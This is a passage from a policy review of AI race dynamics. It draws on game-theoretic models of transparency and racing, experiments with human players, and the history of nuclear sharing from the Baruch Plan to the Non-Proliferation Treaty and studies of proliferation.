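| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Risk of disaster if capabilities are equal | Risk of disaster if one state is 0.8 ahead in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 6% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 24% |

At a decisiveness of 6, equal states each choose a safety level of only 0.37, because a small sacrifice of safety noticeably improves their chances of winning. If one state is 0.8 ahead, it raises its safety to 0.86 and still wins four times in five. Rivals therefore take fewer precautions when they learn that they are close than when they learn that they are far apart. At a decisiveness of 2, both effects are small. Equal states take full precautions because cutting them would hardly improve their chances, and a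 state that is behind gambles modestly on getting lucky.

Neither state can know before their capabilities are revealed whether the facts will be reassuring, so Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all the capabilities the two states might have. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and the same enmity, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and less dangerous when it is higher. As in the older model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

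Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures and the remaining steps become clear. On this account, publishing who is ahead is helpful early in a race and harmful near the end. For example, in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they had begun to hide their results and rush safety checks.

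AI may have moved towards the harmful end since 2023, when Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect it within ten years and that a few think it has arrived. But even if human-level AI is close, the last few months of a lead may not be decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper on whether countries might choose a moratorium on superintelligence, uses a similar formula in which uncertainty about the technology reduces the value of a lead.

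Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases:

- **A large gap, known to all.** Most states that could build nuclear weapons have not tried. Emery-Xu and colleagues reason that these states know they are far behind, and prefer safe civilian technology to a race they would lose.
- **A large gap, badly known.** In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built faster. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.
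- **A small gap, known to all.** After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave new priority to its own neglected satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later.
- **A small gap, kept secret.** South Africa built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its neighbours or the superpowers.

The missile case is the most useful for AI because it shows how a false claim about progress differs from a verified one. The Soviet Union wanted to seem too far ahead to catch, but instead it frightened the United States into racing. Verified evidence that the Soviet arsenal was small might have prevented the build-up. The cases do not test the model, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one to fit each combination. They also have other possible explanations. Sputnik, for example, also hurt American prestige, and the rocket that carried it could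 carry a warhead.

Both models also assume that everyone agrees about capabilities when they are public. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would be true of AI. Common measures of capability would reduce disagreement, but they could also produce the dangerous case in the table if they showed that the rivals were level.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In the models so far, each side makes one decision and the race ends. Neither side can see what the other does and respond, so information only helps each side calculate its chances. When rivals can respond to each other's moves, they also need to know whether the other side is keeping its pace or has stopped, and there is a stronger case that this kind of knowledge calms the race.

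Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep improving their technology until they choose to stop. A firm that stops cannot start again. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on the technology of the more advanced firm. At some point the risk becomes high enough that each firm would prefer to stop if the other did too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because whoever stops first knows that the other will follow.

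If the news travels slowly, the rival of a firm that stops first pulls ahead in the meantime, and the danger to both keeps growing. When the delay is long enough, it is rational for both firms to race forever, which makes a disaster certain. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, this can happen if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. The firms can tolerate a longer delay if the technology is more dangerous, but they need faster news if further progress is more profitable.

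Faster news does not always help, though, and partial transparency can be worse than either very little or a great deal. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of trust, two firms may be able to stop at the same moment if news is slow, because waiting to check on each other would take too long. When news is somewhat faster, each firm prefers to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When news is faster still, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow. In their example, the firms can stop together when the average delay is 2.5 units but not when it is 1, and stopping first becomes worthwhile at about 0.6.

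In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down and speed up again. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate, and that a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading AI gets ahead of it. The firms can race or keep pace with safety. Each firm sees its rival's AI only when the rival releases it. A firm that secretly races before release builds up a lead that its rival cannot remove by racing later. For example, if safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

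Suppose, as an invented example, that racing makes a firm's own profits grow by 40% a year, that a racing rival reduces them by 20% a year, and that safety again advances at half the maximum speed. If being ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster of less than 10% a year, the firms cannot sustain restraint, however open they are. Above 20%, they can sustain it however long hidden models take to become visible, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody is watching. Between 10% and 20%, they can sustain it only if hidden models become visible soon enough. Even then, both firms may race because each expects the other to.

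Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting outside evaluators who follow their internal work. These evaluators would mainly find out whether a firm had broken its word. Publishing a ranking of laboratories would instead let a country see that it was level with its rival, without giving it a reason to expect restraint. However, inspectors who check a promise to slow down will usually also learn something about who is ahead, so an agreement cannot fully separate the two kinds of information.

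Both papers are about profit-seeking companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results may carry over to the United States and China. States that fear domination would value a secret lead more than these firms do, and would probably need faster detection. Fudenberg and Koh also assume, as Katzke and Futerman do, that both sides agree on the danger.

### Know-how and methods for making AI safe

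Knowing that a rival has built a powerful system is different from knowing how to build one. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separately considers openness about source code, scientific results, data, capabilities, goals and safety techniques. Bostrom thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term. In the long term, publishing code and science could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI was arriving. The leader could then lose its lead by adopting any safety measure that slowed its work or made its system weaker. Openness about safety techniques and developers' goals seemed to him more clearly beneficial.

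This matches the result that a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, but later models add conditions. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that a close race is much less dangerous when a small lead does little to decide who wins, so publishing know-how early in a technology's life may do little harm by narrowing the gap. A leader that trades technology for restraint can stop sharing know-how if its rival starts to race, but it cannot attach that condition to published methods, because anyone can use them.

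Later work also complicates Bostrom's favourable view of sharing safety methods. Better safety methods reduce the danger of using a technology at any given speed, but states may respond by taking risks they would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and colleagues find that this response can offset some of the benefit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms can keep advancing while they wait for safety to catch up. But both firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI. Neither result is a reason to withhold safety methods, but the methods alone may not slow anybody down.

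A safety warning can also reveal who is ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and started a programme to help defenders repair them. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this problem with a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger. Outsiders use the warning to protect themselves. A rival laboratory reasons that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, and decides whether to speed up.

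The warning confirms to the rival that rushing is dangerous, which is a reason for caution, but it also suggests that the rival is behind. The rival sometimes speeds up if the evidence of progress outweighs the evidence of danger. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from being chased, so they withhold warnings more often, and some dangers that defenders could have dealt with stay hidden.

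Paying laboratories to report dangers brings more warnings but also more racing. Suppose, in an invented case, that 70% of laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the laboratory issuing a warning is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. When a report is worth 1.1 to the laboratory that makes it, the rival speeds up after 40% of warnings. If a subsidy raises that to 1.65, laboratories issue 50% more warnings, but the rival speeds up after 60% of them. The subsidy leads more of the advanced laboratories to report, which makes each warning a stronger sign of progress, until the rival speeds up often enough to deter some of them again.

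Ding proves that if a laboratory reports only to prevent an accident that would harm it too, voluntary warnings reduce the total risk even though they provoke some racing, but large outside rewards can reverse this. If laboratories also had a confidential channel to defenders, rivals would be less likely to race after each public warning. Shared testing bodies could provide such a channel, so long as members trusted them not to reveal each developer's progress.

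Ding notes that the public record cannot establish whether the April announcement changed any competitor's plans, but gives one documented case of a laboratory responding to rumours of progress alone, without any published method. OpenAI reported that it began a special effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

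### What people do when they play

All these models assume players who calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave, using 338 participants recruited online. Each participant ran one of two companies in a race and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step. Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100, which the two split if they were level.

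A company that won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned, with a probability that rose with its share of unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum probability of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, they predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

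The rival's behaviour mattered more. A participant's odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly 80–90% higher if the rival had just chosen it. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, which gives the paper its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result only just reaches statistical significance, and it disappears when the analysis leaves out the participant's first choice. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

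The experiment cannot show whether public knowledge calms a race, because every participant could see the rival's progress, earnings and last choice. It also gave participants who were far behind little reason to choose the safe option. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a company that was certain to lose could keep choosing the better-paid unsafe option without risk. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a state that is far behind acts more cautiously partly because recklessness could cause a disaster for everyone. The experiment had no shared disaster, and losing meant only missing a prize, which does not closely resemble the fear of an enemy.

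Other researchers have had language models play in place of people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same game, along with versions that have more than two companies, and finds that leading models follow more extreme policies than people do. Simulated players may therefore be a poor guide to how governments would behave.

An older experiment gives better evidence about communication. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had students play a game with the structure of a Stag Hunt. They varied whether neither player, one player or both could announce a non-binding intention beforehand. The players reliably reached the best outcome when both could make announcements, but not when only one could. This supports the idea that rivals who both prefer restraint can achieve it by communicating. However, the players had no arsenals or secrets, and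 a broken promise cost them only a little money. The result also does not apply to a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player has a reason to promise restraint and then break the promise.

Tabletop exercises include more of the politics. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies and decide over several turns what to develop and whom to work with, while facilitators judge the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, races often destabilised the simulated world, and good outcomes tended to depend on international cooperation. Players reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Cybersecurity strongly influenced who stayed ahead.

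These observations help identify problems that a formal model leaves out, such as theft or a company whose interests differ from its government's, but they cannot show how often such problems would occur. The designers decided in advance how AI would progress and what made it dangerous, and the facilitators' rulings shaped what followed. The games also did not compare groups that knew their rivals' progress with otherwise identical groups that did not.

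None of these experiments isolates the effect of shared access. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the loser could not use the winner's technology, and the students in the 1992 experiment had no technology to share. Researchers could test the effect directly with a small change to the online race, guaranteeing the loser part of the prize in some races and letting the winner withdraw that share in others. For now, the claim that guaranteed access leads a laggard to race less depends on models and on what states have done in the past.

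## How shared atomic energy was tried after 1945

The longest record of states sharing a dangerous technology comes from atomic energy. Like AI, it had civilian benefits as well as military uses, and the United States was far ahead of other countries for four years after 1945. In 1946 it offered to put its atomic plants under international ownership. From 1953 it gave other countries civilian nuclear help in return for promises not to use it for weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made that exchange a general rule. In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know how they guarded weapons against unauthorised use.

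### International ownership

In January 1946 the American secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the American bomb project (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (reproduced by Famous Trials), the consultants rejected a ban on bombs backed by inspectors. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. If each country ran its own reactors, they argued, no inspection could give reasonable security, and the rivalry would itself encourage cheating. They proposed instead that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of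 making bomb material. Nations and companies could do safer work, such as medical research and running small reactors.

Ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. Under a ban, an inspector who found a uranium mine would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the ore. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants also wanted the Authority to do research, including on explosives. Inspectors who fell behind the science would miss new ways of cheating, and good scientists would not join an agency that only policed other people's work.

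The plan had two defences against breakout. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, others would still have theirs. It would also "denature" reactor fuel by adding material that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was.

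In the passage on the transition in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published by Atomic Archive, the consultants expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years anyway. They acknowledged that disclosing theoretical knowledge might shorten a rival's bomb programme by a year or so, though it might make no real difference. The bombs, stockpiles and factories would stay on American soil for most of the transition, which would leave the United States well placed if the plan collapsed. This was meant to reassure Americans, but it gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the plan.

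### Why the Soviet Union refused

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a stricter version on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs dangerous activities** | The Authority, including all mining | The Authority, but private firms do much of the mining | National governments |
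| **When America gives up its bombs** | Late in a transfer whose timetable states would negotiate | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Who punishes cheats** | Left open | The United Nations, with no veto | Each state under its own laws; the Security Council, with the veto |

The two sides disagreed most deeply about the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's proposal had the opposite fault, because the United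 States would have disarmed before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

Jervis's advice to break a large exchange into many small ones assumes that both sides can give up things of similar value at each step. In 1946 the United States had weapons to surrender and the Soviet Union had mainly secrets, so any order of steps left one of them exposed.

Secrecy also protected the Soviet programme from attack. Some American generals wanted to strike before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe report that military planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities. Inspectors could have revealed where those facilities were, so inspections thorough enough to reassure American leaders would probably have looked to Soviet leaders like preparation for war.

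The public argument was mostly about the veto. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech published by Atomic Archive, Baruch insisted that no great power should be able to veto its own punishment. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the point hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Security Council's approval. The Soviets objected partly to who would control the new body. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation predicted that any controlling organisation would in reality be American.

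On 30 December 1946, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, New York Herald Tribune, 1946). The plan then went to the Security Council, where it failed because the Soviet Union had a veto.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses Soviet documents showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection bodies, but he may have done so only to look reasonable and deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb and knew Truman would not give up the American one.

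Many American officials were unenthusiastic too. They wanted the bomb to offset larger Soviet armies, and they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, called the comparison between Soviet and American industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Stafford and Trager's bargain requires a leader that worries about being caught and a laggard that doubts it can catch up. Neither condition held in 1946, because the United States was complacent and the Soviet Union was confident of catching up.

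Both sides then armed quickly. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 between them. Because joint ownership never began, the episode cannot show whether it would have slowed the buildup.

In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, without asking for anything in return. Groves supported publication, partly to mark the limit of what scientists could discuss, and thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Soviet readers who compared two editions noticed that the second left out a problem with the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Publication helped the Soviet Union catch up but gave it no reason to limit its own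 bomb program.

### Atoms for Peace and the agency

In December 1953 President Eisenhower made a more modest offer to the United Nations, known as Atoms for Peace. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give nuclear material to an international stockpile, which other countries could draw on for research and power. Eisenhower also hoped to limit the Soviet arsenal, since material in the stockpile could not go into bombs. The United States dropped the joint stockpile during the negotiations to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Davenport (2022) notes in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency. The United States kept the civilian part and sent small research reactors and fuel to countries around the world.

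The Soviet government was sceptical at first. In May 1954 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, voiced concern that the plan might make more material available for weapons. Holloway (2016), in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, finds that Moscow eventually joined the talks to gain influence and scientific contacts, and to stop the United States from dominating civilian atomic energy. The Soviet Union also supported India and other developing countries when they opposed inspections. The superpowers could therefore share an institution while competing within it.

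The agency opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The checks, called safeguards and described in *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program* (Stern and Pepper, 2013), work much like an audit. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors visit, measure samples and compare the results with the declaration. Between visits, cameras record movements, and seals on stores and reactor hatches show whether anyone has opened them, though a seal cannot stop a theft. The system is meant to reveal a theft early enough for other governments to respond, and to discourage states that expect detection.

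Safeguards were slow to start. The agency hired its first inspector two years after it opened and carried out its first inspection in 1962. Developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted inspections to ration the technology, so the early rules were weak and covered only some facilities in a few states. Money has also been short. Stern and Pepper put the agency's spending on safeguards in 2011 at about $160 million, with members giving more than $30 million a year in additional money, staff and equipment. The United States provided roughly half of this additional support, so the agency relied heavily on the strongest nuclear power for its tools.

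There is little sign that Atoms for Peace made the superpowers arm less. A transfer similar to the one Eisenhower proposed did take place forty years later. Under a programme that began in 1993, Russia turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations, as Three Mile Island Alert's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* recounts. But the Cold War was over by then. The easing of the rivalry had made the sharing possible, and the arms race had already mostly subsided.

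Countries that received nuclear help could misuse it. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* discusses Leonard Weiss's charge that the Atoms for Peace programme may have sped the spread of nuclear weapons. In the best-known case, India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the explosion prompted the United States to lead efforts to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate export controls, and helped bring about a stricter American export law in 1978. Statistical studies have since tested whether India was an exception.

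Iraq exposed a different weakness by running a secret weapons programme alongside the sites that inspectors visited. Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked the material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agency's members drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Signing it is voluntary, and several states have refused.

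The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* observes that no country with full safeguards and a good record at the agency has made weapons material in its declared facilities. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a government that wants to cheat will prefer an undeclared facility, and one that is caught loses its good record and no longer counts. It is better evidence that inspectors can monitor shared technology than that sharing removes the desire for a bomb.

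### What the treaty exchanged

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Its other members accept safeguards and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to pass weapons on. All members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agree to exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, says these terms are usually read as a bargain in which most states give up the bomb in return for civilian technology and progress towards disarmament. Stafford and Trager's formal model starts from the same reading.

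The popular account of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may overstate how much the offer of civilian nuclear technology persuaded governments to sign. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes, argues that this account hides a conflict between two fears that drove the negotiations, fear of weapons spreading to more countries and fear of the superpowers' arms race. A government worried about weapons spreading had a reason to sign even without civilian help, because the treaty also bound its neighbours.

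Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than leaders once feared. In March 1963, when four states had tested them, President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five might have them by the 1970s. Nine states have them now, five of which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

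The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome does not measure the treaty's effect. Kennedy was seeking support for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. Several others, including Sweden, Italy, Taiwan, South Korea, Brazil and Argentina, explored building one but did not.

Alliances are a strong rival explanation. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build weapons, and civilian technology only increased their ability to do so. American guarantees, rather than this technology, protected them from the Soviet Union and China. Cleary studied American efforts in the 1970s to keep Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making their own nuclear fuel, a step that brings a country close to a bomb. The results were mixed, and usually depended most on the country's relationship with Washington.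 A government was most likely to give way if it considered that relationship vital and believed that making fuel would endanger it. South Korea, which relied on American troops, cancelled the purchase of a French plant in 1976. Pakistan, which feared India and had no comparable protection, continued its efforts.

Guarantees do not explain everything either. Britain and France built their own weapons even though they were American allies, and Sweden gave up its programme without belonging to an alliance. The superpowers also worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Davenport notes that the United States prioritised agreeing the treaty's text with the Soviet Union over its plans to share nuclear weapons more widely with European allies.

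Security guarantees probably did more than civilian technology to restrain the states that could most easily have built a bomb, because guarantees eased their fear of attack. Davenport describes access to technology as a necessary trade-off for control over how states would use it, which suggests that sharing did more to get states to accept inspections than to restrain them. Those inspections could still reduce racing indirectly by showing each country that its neighbours were keeping their promises.

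The treaty did little to slow the growth of the two largest arsenals in its early years. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. The superpowers had promised only to negotiate about their own weapons, and inspectors could not enforce that promise.

### Making the fuel supply dependable

A country that imports reactor fuel depends on its supplier. American law requires a formal agreement before the United States exports reactors or their fuel, and sets out when cooperation should end (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). An importer that worries about being cut off has a reason to build its own uranium enrichment plant, which can also produce uranium for bombs.

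A fuel bank is meant to remove that reason. An international body keeps a reserve of fuel and promises it to any qualifying country whose normal supply fails for political reasons. The agency runs such a bank in Kazakhstan. It opened in 2017 and holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill the core of one large power reactor.

Before the bank opened, Cleary doubted that countries needed one, because the world market already supplied plenty of fuel and most buyers had no trouble getting it. In Cleary's view, a government that still wanted its own plant probably had other motives, such as prestige, commercial interest or the option of building a weapon.

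Some of these motives appeared in American talks with Iran in the 1970s. The Shah planned a large nuclear power programme and wanted to reprocess used fuel, which yields plutonium. American negotiators suggested a reprocessing plant jointly owned by several countries. Iran refused in October 1975. The American ambassador reported that Iranian officials resented the idea as a way of imposing foreign control and thought it unrealistic given Iran's relations with its neighbours. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, supported shared plants in public but privately called the concept a "fraud". He feared that a host government could expel its foreign partners, who might be reluctant to protest because they had other interests to protect.

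Joint ownership could therefore fail to reassure either side, because the host saw it as a restriction and the supplier worried that the host might one day seize the plant. Iran might refuse even a generous offer out of wounded pride, so a refusal did not prove that it wanted a bomb.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

Permissive action links are devices that prevent a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which sat on allied aircraft guarded by very few Americans. The first were mechanical combination locks. Later versions were electronic and could disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

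American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar protection, because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer would have been as deadly as one ordered by Moscow. John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described the American devices in a public speech in December 1962. Rendall and colleagues cite this openness as a precedent for sharing AI safety methods.

This kind of sharing needed no international body or inspectors, because the Soviet Union had little to gain by cheating. A lock does not increase a missile's range or a warhead's explosive force. The United States benefited if the Soviet Union used the idea and lost almost nothing if it did not. One possible drawback, of the kind in Stafford and colleagues' model, was that a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep them at higher readiness.

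The locks did not lead either side to arm less, and they were not meant to. They may not have changed Soviet practice much either, because Moscow already kept tight central control of its weapons for its own reasons.

Sharing the general idea was also easier than sharing the device. A detailed design can reveal how a warhead works, which is partly why the United States did not give the technology to China in the 1990s or to Pakistan after 2001. The United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal in other ways. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A rival may therefore accept safety advice but refuse equipment it cannot fully inspect.

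### What differs for AI

The 1946 plan depended on uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it, rich deposits occurred in relatively few places, and it had few other commercial uses. Oppenheimer's group wrote that if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron or some other common material", control would be vastly more difficult. Advanced chips are the closest AI has to such an ingredient, since few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide, but businesses everywhere use them for ordinary work. An international body therefore could not claim every data centre as the Authority would have claimed every mine. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing, and Oppenheimer's group had designed its plan to avoid that kind of question about purpose.

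AI also differs from atomic energy in who owns it. In 1946 the American government could offer its atomic plants to the United Nations because it had built and paid for them. Private companies lead the development of AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep doing so regardless of what governments do. A government that wanted to pool its country's best models would have to buy them or compel their owners to take part. These companies already sell AI around the world, whereas the economic value of atomic energy was still uncertain in the 1940s.

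The same AI model can also serve both civilian and military purposes. Turning uranium reactor fuel into bomb material takes further work in special plants, which gives inspectors something to look for and other states some warning. A government could move an AI model from a tax office to a military headquarters without changing it. Hosted access would let the supplier watch for military use, but customers would still depend on the supplier, which is the problem fuel banks were meant to solve. A reserve would also help less with AI than with uranium, because a stored model soon falls behind the newest ones, while stored fuel can still run a reactor years later.

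It is also harder to know how much AI a state needs than how many nuclear weapons it needs. Once a state can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its safety, so it can stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. An ally's guarantee could replace a national bomb because a modest arsenal was enough to deter an attack, but nobody yet knows what a comparable guarantee would require if AI kept improving.

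The locks are the easiest of these precedents to apply, at least to safety methods with a narrow purpose, such as protecting a model from theft. Other safety methods are less neutral. For example, a technique that makes a model follow its operator's instructions more reliably reduces the risk of an accident but also makes the model more useful to an army.

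## Did peaceful nuclear help spread weapons? The statistical studies

Political scientists have compared countries that received civilian nuclear help with countries that did not, to find out whether India's use of a civilian reactor for its 1974 device was an exception. Their studies are the largest body of quantitative evidence on sharing a dual-use (civilian and military) technology.

Most of the studies follow every country year by year to test whether the help a country has already received makes it more likely to start a weapons programme or obtain its first bomb. Both events are rare. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, so one or two cases can change a result. The studies cover only the spread of weapons to new countries, and do not measure whether sharing reduced racing between the United States and the Soviet Union.

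### Ordinary civilian cooperation

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to end up with a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that suppliers usually think harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.

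Fuhrmann argues that peaceful nuclear help leaves behind trained people, equipment and a nuclear bureaucracy. A government that later feels threatened can build a bomb more easily than if it had started from nothing, so a smaller threat may be enough to lead it to try.

*The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral dissertation, contains an earlier version of the analysis. It estimates that each additional agreement raised a country's yearly risk of starting a weapons programme by about 11%, and its risk of acquiring a weapon by 8–12%, depending on whose dates for the weapons programmes Fuhrmann used. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it began a weapons programme by one dating. Fuhrmann puts the increase in its risk over that decade at 88%, which is eight times 11%. The increases compound in this type of model, so the figure should be about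 130%.

Other factors mattered more than any single agreement. A long-running rivalry with another state raised the risk of starting a weapons programme by 868%, and having enough industry to support one raised it by 325%.

The main weakness of the count is that it weights every agreement equally, whether it led to a reactor or to very little. By this measure, Luxembourg, with 63 agreements, received more nuclear help than India, with 39.

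### Help with the most sensitive technology

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counted only the help most useful for making weapons: bomb designs, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or assistance in building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. Six suppliers gave such help to twelve countries between 1945 and 2000. A recipient's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons was about eight times that of a similar country without such help (an increase of 711%). Among countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

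Individual cases show how this kind of help works. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was running, so Pakistan gained practical skills that blueprints do not convey and avoided years of trial and error.

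However, only three of the nine countries that acquired weapons (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Kroenig removed each in turn from the analysis and the finding held, but it depends on very few cases, some of which are hard to classify. Kroenig's list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with plutonium extraction from 1980, although Kroenig's case history describes Egypt as repeatedly failing to find a supplier. The list excludes India because research reactors do not count as sensitive help.

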